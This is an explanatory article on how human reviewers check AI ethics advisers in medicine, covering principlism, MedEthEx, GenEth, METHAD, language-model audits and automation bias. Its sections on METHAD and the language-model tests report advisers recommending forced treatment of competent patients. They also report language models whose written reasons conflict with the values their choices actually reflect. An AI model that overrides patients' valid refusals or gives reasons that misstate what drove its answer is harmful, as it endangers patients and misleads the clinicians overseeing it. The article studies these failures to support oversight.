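# Human oversight of AI ethical recommendations in medicine: validation, automation bias and the limits of autonomy

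## What an AI ethics adviser does and what its human reviewer is meant to check

An AI ethics adviser is a computer system that recommends what to do in a clinical ethical dilemma. Some research teams have built dedicated systems for this, and clinicians can also ask a general language model such as ChatGPT. Either way, a human reviewer (the treating clinician, an ethicist or a hospital committee) should check the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

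Medical ethicists have long illustrated these dilemmas with the case of an adult Jehovah's Witness who is losing a great deal of blood from a duodenal ulcer. Surgery with a transfusion offers the best chance of saving his life. He is mentally competent and knows that he may die, but he refuses blood because of his faith. He will accept surgery and any treatment that does not use blood. As Macklin explains in *Applying the four principles* (2003), respect for the patient's own decision requires the physician to comply, even if the patient dies. The duty to do good supports giving the transfusion, and so does the duty to avoid harm, because withholding a proven treatment is a deliberate choice with a harmful result. *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, found that every paper it covered on these refusals framed them in much the same way, as a conflict between doing good and respecting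 patient autonomy, the patient's right to decide about their own care.

A full recommendation in this case might be to confirm that the patient has the capacity to decide and is speaking freely, then respect the refusal and operate with non-blood products. Reviewers often get less than that. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit built on 60 written dilemmas, collected a yes or a no from each model, along with its reported confidence and its reason. METHAD, the purpose-built adviser that Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). A reviewer who receives only "0.2" or "no" still has to find out the reasons for it.

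### The four principles

METHAD rests on principlism, the approach to medical ethics that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Several recent tests of language models use it too. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), groups its norms under four headings:

- respect for autonomy, which concerns people's capacity to make their own decisions;
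- non-maleficence, the avoidance of harm to others;
- beneficence, which covers providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs;
- justice, the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

Each of the four principles is a *prima facie* obligation, which means it binds unless a weightier obligation conflicts with it in the case at hand. The term comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who gave keeping a promise as an example. Ross wrote in *What Makes Right Actions Right* that someone who faces several such duties at once has to study the situation until he reaches "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one of them matters most there. Beauchamp considers the principles stronger than rules of thumb but weaker than absolute requirements.

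Beauchamp and Childress call this weighing "balancing", and *Compassionate Principlism* reproduces their example. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another day, and whether a colleague could take the patient. Most of her deliberation is fact-finding, and the weight of the promise changes with the answers. So any single figure for how much an adviser values patient autonomy is an average over the cases used to obtain it, and may be a poor guide to the next patient.

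Beauchamp says that principlism does not rank its four principles, and he thinks resolving conflicts between them unavoidably takes judgement, as it does in law. His history of medical ethics also suggests caution about rankings. In 1803 the physician Thomas Percival held that a patient's right to the truth could be "suspended, and even annihilated" when the truth might kill him. A ranking fixed then would have put the patient's medical benefit first, but medical ethics has since moved a long way towards self-determination.

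Some in this tradition give autonomy more weight than the other principles. Gillon, in *Ethics needs principles* (2003), calls respect for autonomy "first among equals". He would honour a refusal of transfusion even from a father whose young family depends on his earnings, mainly because he thinks a system that permitted compulsory treatment of competent adults would do far more harm than good. Macklin, discussing a similar case, accepts that the harm to the family could set beneficence against the patient's wishes. She still gives priority to the patient's own view of what is good for him, because physicians owe more to their patients than to other people. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, also observe that patient autonomy often takes precedence in practice. But Gillon accepts that other people and cultures may legitimately strike a different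 balance, so a reviewer has no official set of weights to compare with an adviser's.

### What ethics consultants do

Hospitals had ways of getting advice on ethically difficult cases before anyone proposed automating it. A clinical ethics committee is a hospital group that gives this advice, and many hospitals also use individual consultants or small teams. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) describes their work in the draft third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. Patients, relatives or staff bring a question about a current patient. The consultants read the records, talk to the people involved, establish the facts and what each person values, and identify which options are ethically acceptable and why. They also mediate disputes.

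Consultants' recommendations most often concern the process, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, assessing the patient's capacity, or holding another family meeting next week. Consultants also advise against plans that would be unethical. When more than one option is acceptable, ASBH warns them to be careful about recommending a single one, since they may be imposing their own values. When people can't agree, it often helps to ask who has the right to decide. A well-informed patient with capacity may refuse any recommended treatment.

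An AI adviser that takes a case description and returns a yes or no skips the conversations that are part of an ethics consultation. It also picks one option in exactly the cases where the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) urges restraint. The human reviewer has to do some of that missing work, because otherwise no one will.

### Weights a reviewer can read and weights someone must infer

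A principle's weight is how much it counts when principles conflict. In a purpose-built adviser like METHAD, the weights are explicit because every element of the network has a name, such as "autonomy", and an ethicist can look up how strongly each one influences the result.

A general language model contains no such table. Researchers have to infer how it weighs principles by giving it many dilemmas and recording which principles its choices favor. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with 12 models and 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, and put the same cases to 25 physicians. They asked each model about each case ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the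 same option. The models' answers were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. A reviewer who asks a chatbot again and gets the same reply therefore can't infer from it whether doctors would agree.

### Are clinicians already asking chatbots about ethics?

Some physicians are probably asking AI ethical questions, such as whether to override a refusal, though the evidence is thin. In *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, the marketing-research outlet EMARKETER reported a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries. It found that 92% used generative AI in their clinical practice, with no specialty below 85%. These figures cover every kind of use, from paperwork to diagnosis, so they don't show how many physicians have asked AI about overriding a refusal.

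The trade article *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) gives no usage figures to support its headline. It consists mainly of ethicists' opinions, along with an informal test in which the bioethicist Craig Klugman put simple and complex cases to Google's Gemini. The more detail Klugman gave, the less certain the answers became, and in every case Gemini recommended an ethics consultation. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested later were far more decisive, but they were instructed to pick one of two options, so the difference may be due as much to the question format as to progress in the models. Klugman worries that clinicians who dislike what an ethicist is likely to tell them could turn to a chatbot instead, because it is less likely to challenge them.

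### The reviewer's five checks

"Do I agree with this?" is a poor question for a reviewer, because it runs several different questions together. They are easier to answer separately:

1. Are the facts right?
2. Did the adviser take account of every relevant consideration?
3. Is the weighting defensible?
4. Does the recommendation break a hard constraint, a rule that no weighing may override?
5. Does the verdict follow from the facts, the considerations and the weights?

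The facts come first because an error in them undermines every later step. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood in a registered advance directive and a power of attorney. When she was admitted with serious internal bleeding in 2018, she signed a further refusal. Her hospital transferred her to one in Madrid known for treatment without transfusion. Before she arrived, the Madrid doctors faxed a duty judge for instructions. They wrote, falsely, that she had refused "all types of treatment", and said she had done so verbally, without mentioning any of the documents. The judge, who did not know who she was or exactly what she wanted, authorised whatever would save her life. Surgeons gave her blood without telling her. The Court unanimously found a violation of her right to respect for private life,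 and held that the missing information had had a determinative effect on the decision.

The judge was doing a reviewer's job, though no computer was involved, and had to work under time pressure from somebody else's summary. A reviewer who sees only the text that a colleague typed into an ethics adviser is in the same position. The remedy is to check the record and, where possible, speak to the patient, who may reveal things that an adviser will not find in the notes. Macklin mentions anecdotal evidence that some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood in front of relatives or a church elder and then accept it when a physician speaks to them alone.

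Missing considerations are harder for a reviewer to spot than wrong facts because the omissions don't appear in the adviser's text. For example, an adviser might not mention the patient's dependent children. Whether the children should count depends on whom a physician has a duty to benefit, which is disputed, so the reviewer needs to know whether and how the adviser settled that question. Some considerations are missing by design. The pilot version of METHAD left out justice altogether, so a reviewer would have to add it.

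The reviewer has to judge whether a reasonable person could defend the weighting, even if the reviewer would have weighed things differently. The reviewer can use Beauchamp and Childress's test, which *Challenging Operations*, a paper on ethical decisions in humanitarian aid, sets out as six conditions. Someone who overrides one principle in favour of another must have good reasons for preferring it, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, and no morally preferable alternative. They must also choose the smallest infringement that will achieve the aim, limit its bad effects and treat everyone affected impartially. Suppose an adviser recommends transfusing the man with the ulcer against his will. The prospect of saving him is realistic, but the recommendation does much worse on alternatives, because he has agreed to surgery without blood, and forcing a transfusion on him is hardly a small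 infringement.

That recommendation would also break a hard constraint, the rule against treating a competent adult who refuses. The rule is workable because it applies only under certain conditions, though it looks out of place in principlism, since Beauchamp rejects absolute rules. For the European Court, a refusal of life-saving treatment in an emergency must be clear, specific and current, and must come from someone with legal capacity who decides freely and understands the consequences. If there are reasonable grounds for doubt, and reasonable efforts fail to settle them, the duty to protect life prevails. If the patient were a two-year-old whose parents refused the blood, both Gillon and Macklin would have the doctors transfuse. The reviewer therefore has to check the facts to establish whether the rule applies to this patient, as well as confirm that the adviser contains it.

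When the weights are explicit, checking whether the verdict follows is close to arithmetic. With a language model, the reviewer has only its written reasons, which may not be what produced the answer. Chandak and colleagues cite several studies in which models made choices that conflicted with the values they had stated. In their own test, models frequently acknowledged values on both sides of a case and then chose the same option nearly every time. Such reasons can list the considerations well without showing which one determined the decision.

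### Automation bias, and two meanings of autonomy

All five checks take effort, and a ready-made answer makes it tempting to skip them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own checking. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the legal scholar Sara Gerke raises it as a risk of bioethics tools. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, such as by approving the transfusion the adviser recommends even though a signed refusal is in the file. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something the adviser did not flag, such as the elder who has not left the bedside since the patient arrived.

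Over-reliance means following advice that the reviewer should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the reviewer should have followed, as a clinician might who distrusts any machine on moral questions. Both terms describe outcomes, so neither applies to a reviewer who approves sound advice without reading it. The decision is right for this patient, but nobody has checked it, and a high approval rate cannot show whether reviewers are checking the advice or just accepting it. The problem is worse in ethics than in diagnosis because a biopsy may eventually expose a misread scan, but no later test result will show that someone gave beneficence too much weight.

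Patient autonomy is the patient's power to decide about their own care. System autonomy is how much an AI system may do without a human's prior approval. The two can vary independently. A chatbot with no power to act can still recommend overriding a patient, and a busy reviewer can let the recommendation through. Human approval alone does not protect the patient. People made every decision in the Pindo Mulla case, but in the Court's view the judge's order transferred the power to decide from the patient to her doctors.

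## How an adviser turns principles into a recommendation

Beauchamp and Childress left people to balance the principles using their own judgement. Anyone who builds an ethics adviser has to replace that judgement with a procedure. The procedure affects which mistakes the adviser tends to make and how much of its working a reviewer can see.

### MedEthEx: a rule learned from four patients

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an early prototype that handles a single type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment recommended by a health professional, who must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Forced treatment is not an option. Trying again can make sense because even a competent patient's refusal may not be fully autonomous. The patient may have misunderstood the diagnosis,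 be under pressure from relatives, or be in too much pain to think clearly.

The user scores both actions, trying again and accepting the patient's refusal, on three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Scores run from -2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. A -2 on non-maleficence, for example, means that the action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm. For autonomy, the lowest score is -1, for trying again. Accepting a refusal that the professional has doubts about scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2. Three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

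The team trained the program on four of them. The verdicts reflected the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the team's own ethicist. Each number below is the right action's score minus the other action's, so a positive number supports the verdict.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Verdict | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Patient autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | -4 | -4 | +3 |
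| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | -2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | -2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | -2 |

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The negative examples were the same four cases with the two actions swapped. The program arrived at four conditions, and it prefers an action that meets any one of them:

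- it leads by at least 3 on patient autonomy;
- it trails by no more than 1 on non-maleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on patient autonomy;
- it leads by at least 1 on non-maleficence and trails by no more than 2 on patient autonomy;
- it leads by at least 3 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on patient autonomy.

Under these conditions, the professional should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the professional should accept the refusal. The conditions decide all 18 cases. In the nine that involve a fully autonomous refusal, the deciding condition is the one about a lead of 3 on patient autonomy, however much is at stake. That condition works as a hard constraint, although nobody wrote it in as one; the program derived it from the case of the man who refused the antibiotic.

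Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler design that would give each duty a weight and add up the results. Two of their training cases show the problem, since no set of positive weights fits both. If the weights are *n* for non-maleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for patient autonomy, accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*n* + *b*), so *a* must be more than 1.33 times *n* + *b*. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2(*n* + *b*) to be greater than 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *n* + *b*.

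The result depends on the scoring scale. If a fully autonomous refusal produced a gap of 8 on patient autonomy instead of 3, weights of 1.1, 0.8 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. This would work only because harm and benefit together could never total more than 7.6, so the gap of 8 would always outweigh them and act as a hard constraint.

### GenEth, and the case against learning from ethicists

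Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the method into a general tool, GenEth, which starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, specifying the features that matter, how strongly each is present, and which action is right. The program begins with a principle so loose that any action counts as preferable to any other. It then raises the principle's minimum scores until they rule out every wrong choice, adding a new clause whenever this also rules out a right one. The Andersons used GenEth for reminding patients to take medication and for MedEthEx's refusal dilemma, and outside medicine for search and rescue and assisted driving. Five ethicists who took the same test questions agreed with its answers 88% of the time.

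GenEth is most useful when an ethicist's verdicts on two cases contradict each other. Suppose two patients have identical scores, but the ethicist wants to accept one patient's refusal and challenge the other's. Either one of the verdicts is wrong, or the patients differ in some way the scores don't capture. If they differ, the ethicist has to name the missing feature or grade an existing one more finely. This makes explicit a consideration that an ethics committee can leave unspoken for years.

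The main published criticism comes from Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They object to training a machine on ethicists' intuitions at all, because morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions and professionals' intuitions may be no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence about professionals is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions.

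They also point out that the method offers no guidance where ethicists disagree. The Andersons accept this and think machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to act, but much less serious for an adviser, which can pass the case to its reviewer. Anderson and colleagues gave this as one reason for building advisers first.

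One of Hooker and Kim's objections concerns how the scores treat patient autonomy. They imagine a company that sends a manager to prison on false testimony to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to score -10,001 to outweigh their gains. With one shareholder, -2 would be enough. They see no reason why the wrong done to the manager should depend on how many people profit from it.

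This objection applies to any system that adds up scores, but it is weaker against the rule that MedEthEx learned, under which harm and benefit don't count once a refusal is fully autonomous. Hooker and Kim also grant that the scoring works when the patient is the only person who benefits. In hospitals, though, other people often have something at stake, such as the children of a father who refuses a blood transfusion.

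Hooker and Kim also dispute individual scores. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient declines a dose that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to tell a supervisor. The Andersons count telling as a violation of her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because telling doesn't stop her from doing anything. She may want the refusal kept private, but they class that as a preference and hold that only interference with a person's plans of action violates autonomy. Many clinicians would find that too narrow. A recommendation under review can therefore depend on a disputed moral judgement that someone made when assigning the scores, before the system weighed them.

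### METHAD: a small network with named parts

METHAD covers many more kinds of dilemma than MedEthEx, including abortion, consent in minors, withdrawal of treatment and requests for futile treatment. For all of them, it advises whether staff should carry out a particular treatment. Meier and colleagues based its 20 inputs on what clinical ethics committees usually discuss. They thought that many more inputs would overburden users and many fewer would produce generic advice.

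The user first enters the patient's current health and the likely course without treatment, because an extra month of life can matter much more to one patient than to another. The user then enters the possible gains in length and quality of life, the possible losses, and how likely each is. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one, and another input covers willingness to take risks.

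For patient autonomy, the user enters the patient's age group and decision-making capacity. If capacity is impaired, the user rates how well any advance directive fits the present decision. If there is no directive to rely on, a surrogate decides for the patient, and the user rates how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. When nobody knows what the patient would want, the recommendation is meant to depend on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

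Some of these inputs are much more subjective than they look on the screen. Quality of life is one example, and people without a disability often underestimate how good life with one can be. Meier and colleagues encourage staff to fill in the subjective items together with the patient, so a reviewer should find out whether staff did this.

The inputs feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts (nodes) joined by connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Each connection has a strength and is either positive or negative. For example, greater capacity raises the value of the autonomy node, and a loss of quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node.

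The map works in repeated steps. At each step, every node multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through an S-shaped function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

new value of a node = S(*w*₁ × value of node 1 + *w*₂ × value of node 2 + …)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the connection strengths and S is the S-shaped function. A common choice for S is the logistic function, which turns a total of 0 into 0.5, a total of 2 into 0.88 and a total of 4 into 0.98. Doubling the total from 2 to 4 adds only about 0.1 to the node's value. The steps repeat until the values settle. If the output node's final value is 0.5 or more, the recommendation is to treat.

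Ethicists on the team decided which concepts to include and which to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the strength, or weight, of each connection. The algorithm started with random sets of weights and checked which sets came closest to the right answers on the training cases. It then combined the best sets to produce a new generation, with occasional random changes, and repeated the process until performance was good enough or stopped improving.

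The "right answers" came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the institute's ethics team supplied the decision that a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments as a source because what is legal and what is ethical can differ, and public surveys because they can't convey enough detail about each case. The weights are therefore an estimate of how committees tend to decide, including the mistakes they tend to make. On cases not used to set the weights, METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' decisions 75% of the time.

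### Why METHAD leaves out justice

Theories differ on what makes a distribution of resources fair. Libertarians emphasise free choice, egalitarians equal access, utilitarians the greatest total well-being, and communitarians the good of the community. Health systems differ in the same way. Britain's National Health Service relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long and how well people live, while American health care has traditionally leaned towards individual responsibility. Even people who agreed on a theory could calculate fairness differently.

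METHAD looks only at the individual patient, and its users have to decide for themselves whether, say, a treatment costs too much. Meier and colleagues left such questions out of the pilot because building in any one answer would have meant taking a political position. Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is whether a patient may refuse a transfusion, but it would be a bad choice for allocating the last bed in an intensive care unit, where a METHAD score could look complete while omitting the main issue, the needs of other patients.

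### Why not a deep network, or plain rules?

Deep neural networks learn from very large sets of examples, but Meier and colleagues had 69 cases, which people had to find, describe and label by hand. The networks also develop internal representations that people usually can't interpret, and the team wanted ethicists to be able to inspect what the system had learned and object to it.

Plain logical rules are easy to read and need little data. The team worried that such rules can't express the degrees ethics committees work with, only true and false, and that covering all the interacting factors would take a long list of convoluted rules. MedEthEx partly addresses this, since its rule handles degrees by setting minimum scores. But it covers only three duties and two possible actions, and nobody knows how readable its rule would be if it were extended to cover everything on METHAD's list.

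### The refusals that METHAD got wrong

During development, when a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's support for treating was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label the ethicists had given. If the label was 0, an error of 0.3 would still produce a recommendation not to treat, but an error of 0.6 would produce a recommendation to treat a competent adult by force.

The cause was the training data, in which a treatment with large benefits and few side effects was the right choice in most cases. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, adds that patients usually want such treatments, so their wishes and their medical interests nearly always favoured the same choice. The algorithm had too few cases in which the two conflicted to learn that the patient's wishes should then take priority. The team added variations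 of cases in which patient autonomy was the deciding factor, and the recommendations improved. In their example of a competent patient refusing life-saving treatment, the output first rises sharply in favour of treatment as the medical benefits take effect. It then falls as the influence of the refusal spreads through the network, and ends up against treatment.

ChatGPT had trouble with the same kind of case, although it works differently. In 2023, another team tested it with the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section that doctors considered necessary for her and the baby. Meier criticises the reply for treating overriding her for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding her to protect the baby. He thinks harm to a dependent third party may sometimes outweigh a refusal, but harm to the patient alone may not. Current models are far more capable than the one tested,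 so the test is weak evidence of what they would say. It does suggest that anyone testing an adviser should try refusals by competent patients early on.

The extra training cases made METHAD's error less likely but did not rule it out. The refusal is still one influence among many, and it could be outweighed by an unusually large benefit or by a combination of inputs absent from the training data.

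### When a hard constraint is safer than a weight

In an example with invented numbers, a competent adult refuses a life-saving transfusion. Giving the transfusion scores +0.9 on beneficence, +0.1 on non-maleficence and -1 on patient autonomy. The adviser in this example multiplies each score by the weight of that principle, adds up the results, and recommends treatment if the total is above zero. METHAD itself uses a network instead of a single sum.

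| Weights for beneficence, non-maleficence and patient autonomy | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.02 - 0.40 = -0.02 | Do not treat |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.45 + 0.02 - 0.30 = +0.17 | Treat |

Both sets of weights look reasonable, and few ethicists would choose confidently between them. Yet one leads to a recommendation to respect the refusal, and the other to a recommendation to override it. If the weight on non-maleficence stays at 0.2 and the three weights add up to 1, the total is 0.74 minus 1.9 times the weight on patient autonomy. The recommendation changes from respecting the refusal to overriding it when the weight on autonomy falls below about 0.39.

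That threshold depends on how beneficial the treatment is. If the benefit were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the verdict would change at an autonomy weight of 0.28. So an adviser that gives patient autonomy a weight of 0.3 will respect the refusal of a moderately useful treatment but override the refusal of a life-saving one. A reviewer who tested the adviser only on everyday refusals would see nothing wrong, and METHAD's early error had the same pattern.

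Raising the weight on patient autonomy above 0.5 would protect every competent refusal in this example, because the other two principles together could never outscore it. But the same weight also applies when a patient demands a treatment. Suppose a patient insists on an operation that can only do harm, which scores -1 on beneficence, -1 on non-maleficence and +1 on patient autonomy. With a weight of 0.6 on patient autonomy, the total is +0.2 and the adviser recommends operating. Patients with capacity may refuse any treatment, but they have no matching right to receive any treatment they ask for. Unlike a single weight, a hard constraint can express that difference.

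The adviser has to check whether a patient's refusal is valid before it weighs the principles. If the refusal is valid, the adviser recommends against the treatment without any weighing. This constraint is safer than giving refusal a weight when the size of the benefit should make no difference to the answer, when staff can check the conditions for validity, and when a mistake can't be undone. Competent refusal meets all three criteria. Meier and colleagues call it a right "enshrined in law", and they write that staff should normally follow a valid advance directive unconditionally. Oddly, they left METHAD to learn how to handle both from examples.

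Rules are less helpful when capacity is borderline. Capacity comes in degrees, but clinicians normally declare a patient either capable or incapable of making the decision. METHAD's interface includes an experimental four-step scale: not capable, marginally, moderately and fully capable. Suppose, again for illustration, that moderate capacity reduces the autonomy score from -1 to -0.7, and the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The life-saving transfusion now scores +0.10, so the adviser recommends giving it. A minor treatment with a benefit of only 0.2 scores -0.18, so the adviser recommends respecting the refusal. Many clinicians would consider that sensible, but a rule with a single cut-off would have to treat the two refusals alike.

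An adviser could combine the two by applying a hard constraint to patients who clearly have capacity and weights to the rest. The decision would then depend heavily on the capacity rating. Changing a patient's rating from "fully" to "moderately" capable would remove the constraint, and a clinician who badly wants to treat has a motive to doubt the patient's capacity. The reviewer should therefore check the rating independently before looking at the recommendation. MedEthEx responds less forcefully to doubtful refusals, since the most it can recommend is another conversation with the patient. If there is time, that is often the best option for patients with borderline capacity too.

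### Setting out the conflict for a person to settle

Some recent designs are meant less to reach a verdict than to show the disagreement. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, treat each ethical principle as an assumption that the user can hold or give up. Facts about the case combine with principles to produce arguments for particular actions, and conflicting arguments "attack" each other. The program then works out which sets of principles a person can hold together. The team assigned weights to the facts because it did not want to rank the principles in advance.

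In one example, a care robot brings medication to a seriously ill patient with reduced mental capacity, who refuses it. The risk of physical harm without the medication has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the refusal has a weight of 9 because the patient is very reluctant. The program finds two consistent positions, which are to act beneficently and give the medication, or to respect autonomy and withhold it. In a third position, the user keeps both principles and tolerates a contradiction, with a penalty of 7. Since 9 is more than 7, the program "slightly" favours not giving the medication, and a human operator can overrule it.

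A reviewer can see exactly which principle each option gives up, which neither METHAD's score nor a bare yes or no shows. The weights are a bigger problem, because the 9 measures the patient's reluctance rather than their capacity to decide. If the patient had refused just as competently but more calmly, and the user had entered 6, the same comparison would have favoured giving the medication. A confused patient's refusal would therefore get more weight if shouted than a lucid patient's polite one. Reduced mental capacity enters the calculation only as a factor that raises the risk of harm. The example illustrates a formal method that the team has not yet applied to realistic clinical cases.

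### What a reviewer can and cannot inspect

| Design | Open to inspection | Hard or impossible to see |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Each clause of the rule, and the training cases behind it | Whether the user scored the duties correctly |
| METHAD | The inputs, the named nodes, the strength of every connection, and how the output changed step by step | Reasons in words, and any consideration that has no input |
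| Weighted argumentation | The rules, the weight of each fact, and the principle that each option gives up | Whether the weights measure the right thing |
| General language model | The reasons it writes | Whether those reasons produced the answer |

The best feature of the Andersons' systems is that each clause can be traced to the case it came from. A reviewer who doubts a recommendation can find the clause responsible, look up the original patient, and judge whether the present patient is similar. Few reviewers will have time to do this for every recommendation, but a hospital could check every clause once before the system goes into use.

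Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, credit METHAD with "a high degree of interpretability". That is fair for any single connection, since an ethicist can check that capacity raises the autonomy node and that the strength looks plausible. The combined effect of all 54 connections is much harder to judge by inspection, because values pass through several nodes and the S-shaped function transforms them at each step. The genetic algorithm starts from random guesses, so a second training run on the same cases could produce different weights. A reviewer should know which version is in use and whether its weights stay roughly the same when the developers retrain it.

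Reading the weights won't reveal a relevant input that nobody thought to include. Meier and colleagues give the example of a version with no input for loss of quality of life. Every weight in it could look sensible, but it would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient consented to and that extended life enough, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain.

A general language model has no table showing how much weight it gives each principle, so researchers such as Chandak and colleagues have to infer the weights from its choices. Meier would like a future adviser to give both a precise number and a justification in words. The justification would help only if it came from the same calculation as the number.

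When the weights are explicit, the reviewer can also test the recommendation by changing one doubtful input and running the case again. If the recommendation flips when the patient's capacity is changed from "fully" to "moderately" capable, the reviewer knows to check the capacity assessment most carefully, and can speak to the patient before approving anything.

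## Testing recommendations against human judgement

Changing one input and rerunning the case shows how an adviser handles one patient. To learn how it handles patients in general, a hospital has to give it many cases and compare its verdicts with those of people whose judgement the hospital trusts. The result is usually an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the adviser gives the same verdict as the human judges. The same adviser could score 90% against one group of judges and 60% against another, so someone has to choose the judges before the test can start.

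### Whose judgement should be the standard?

| Standard | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook answers | Experts have worked through the cases, and anyone can look them up | Teaching cases are often tidier than real ones, and a language model may have read the answers in training |
| The developer's ethicists | They are available and know what the adviser's inputs mean | They tend to share the assumptions behind the adviser |
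| A local ethics committee | It knows the hospital's patients, services and law | It sees few cases, and its habits may be bad ones |
| A panel of physicians | They face these decisions at work, and separate votes show how far they disagree | Clinical experience is not training in ethics |
| Public surveys | They reach many people, including future patients | Respondents see little detail, and a majority may care little about a minority's beliefs |
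| Court rulings and regulations | They are public and binding, and courts give reasons | What is lawful is not always ethical, and the law differs between countries |
| The patient's own values | The decision belongs to the patient | They say nothing about the next patient, and may be unknown when the patient can't speak |

Some of METHAD's reference verdicts came from the team's own ethicists, who had also helped design it, so the test partly measured the team's own consistency. Meier and colleagues avoided cases from their own university hospital's committee to reduce the influence of regional and national habits. But a hospital considering an adviser needs to know whether the advice suits its own patients and law, so it should test on local cases as well as published ones.

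Regulations are a good standard where a rule settles the question. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 986 questions derived from 168 articles of Chinese law and regulation on reproduction, in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*. The results are weak evidence of how the models would do in a country with different rules on sperm donation or surrogacy. The method is also less useful for questions that the law largely leaves to patients, families and doctors.

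Staff can ask patients who have capacity about their values. For patients who can't answer, Mugu and colleagues describe two proposals for predicting what they would want. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested using population statistics, and critics replied that relying on data about other people does not respect the patient's autonomy. Earp and colleagues proposed a language model that would draw on the patient's own earlier treatment decisions. A fair test of either proposal would compare its predictions with the choices that people with capacity make for themselves, not with ethicists' opinions.

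For most other purposes, the best standard is probably a panel that mixes clinical ethicists with clinicians, includes some outsiders, and votes before anyone sees the adviser's answers. Testers should keep the individual votes, because if a panel splits five to four, they can't use the case to show that an adviser is wrong. The physicians whom Chandak and colleagues surveyed were often divided.

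### The objection that ethics has no correct answers

Some people hold that value judgements are always relative to a person or a society. If they are right, a score of 75% means only that the adviser matched the opinions of a few ethicists in three quarters of the cases, not that it got those cases right.

Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases. They also expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. The second point may help someone designing a care robot, but it is little help with an AI ethics adviser, which only recommends how humans should treat each other.

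Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. In Percival's day, an adviser that always recommended telling dying patients the truth could have failed a test against leading physicians. An agreement rate therefore measures how closely an adviser matches the judgement of certain people at a certain time, and anyone who reports one should say who those people were.

Testing is still useful despite this objection, because a hospital can learn much of what it needs to know even if some dilemmas have no single right answer. Some recommendations are clearly wrong. If a competent adult has validly refused blood and the adviser recommends giving it by force, the adviser has failed. The law requires the hospital to respect that refusal, even if the hospital doubts that moral truth exists.

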